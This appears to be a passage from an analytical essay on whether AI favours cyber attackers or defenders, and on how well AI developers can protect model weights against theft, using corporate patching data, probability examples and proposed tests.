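NCSC officials have drawn different conclusions about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In its annual review, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage", but only if they invest, because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expects AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term. In Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), he explains that an attacker's AI gets clear feedback on whether an attack worked, while a defender's AI often has no clear sign of success. Defenders also make their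 mistakes on live systems, where a bad patch can take down the VPN, so a person has to check each change.

Both views can be right, because they concern different periods and different defenders. Murphy and Stone draw on work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits if overall investment is low and the defender benefits if it is high. A defender who searches only a little for vulnerabilities will miss most of those an attacker finds, but a thorough enough search can find nearly all of them.

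Suppose an attacker finds ten flaws at random in a system whose owner has already fixed 99% of them. The chance that at least one of the ten still works is 9.6%. If AI lets the attacker find 100 flaws and the owner fix 99.9%, the chance barely changes, at 9.5%. But if the attacker finds 100 and the owner still fixes only 99%, it rises to 63%.

AI is therefore likely to widen the gap between organisations that adopt it quickly for defence and those that adopt it late. AI developers should be among the early adopters, since they have the best models first and can use them without the safeguards placed on public versions. If they do adopt it early, corporate averages will become a worse guide to their security. If they instead put their staff and computing power into building models, much as the CIA's unit prioritised building hacking tools over security, the averages could overstate their security.

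### The argument after repairs

A more careful version of the pessimistic argument would be:

1. Most large networks, including some at wealthy and expert organisations, have at least one neglected machine, account or key at any given time.
2. AI developers attract persistent attackers and have published no evidence that their own networks are exceptions.
3. States can also get in through zero-days, suppliers and insiders, even if no such weakness exists.
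4. A developer should therefore expect to have intruders inside its network, and its weights are safe only if some protection still works after a break-in.
5. Ordinary corporate practice includes few protections of that kind, so it does not reach SL4.

Corporate failure rates support a conclusion about ordinary security practices, not about particular companies. A developer could in principle isolate its weights, cap outgoing data and limit access to a handful of people, which would make the corporate averages nearly irrelevant to its security. Whether any developer will accept these restrictions depends on its incentives, which patching and detection rates don't measure. The argument also gives no probability of theft.

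The corporate rates matter less than the original argument suggested. They are good evidence that networks contain neglected machines, and they are very important for judging a claim to have reached SL1, SL2 or SL3. For SL4, the case would be nearly as strong without them, since states could still get in through zero-days, suppliers and insiders. For SL5, the losses at the CIA and NSA are more relevant than any of the corporate data.

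### What would count against it

Another year without a reported theft would be only weak evidence of good security. Suppose the chance of a theft in a given year is 20%, and 30% of thefts become public within the year. A year without a report would lower the chance that a theft had happened only from 20% to about 15%. The theft of the CIA unit's tools went unreported for most of a year.

Measurements from the machines that can reach the weights would be much more informative. If auditors found that all these machines had met the SL3 patching deadlines for a year, and that none were missing from the inventory, the comparison with ordinary companies would be much weaker. Figures for the best-run tenth of companies in the Qualys or Verizon data would also help. If those companies had no long tail of unfixed flaws, neglect would seem to result from low investment, which a rich developer can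 correct.

The claim that intruders will get in would be doubtful if well-funded attackers, hired to use zero-days and deceive staff, repeatedly failed to gain any foothold in a developer's network. If they got in but consistently failed to extract a dummy file the size of the weights, the developer would have shown that its inner protections work. That result would not refute the argument against ordinary corporate practice, but it would be unfair to apply the argument to that developer.

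The AI Security Institute plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that begin with a foothold inside it. If models that solved Zero Energy failed when attacking from outside, or if staff on a defended network caught them within an hour or two, the corporate rates from 2025 might remain usable for longer than the December result suggests.
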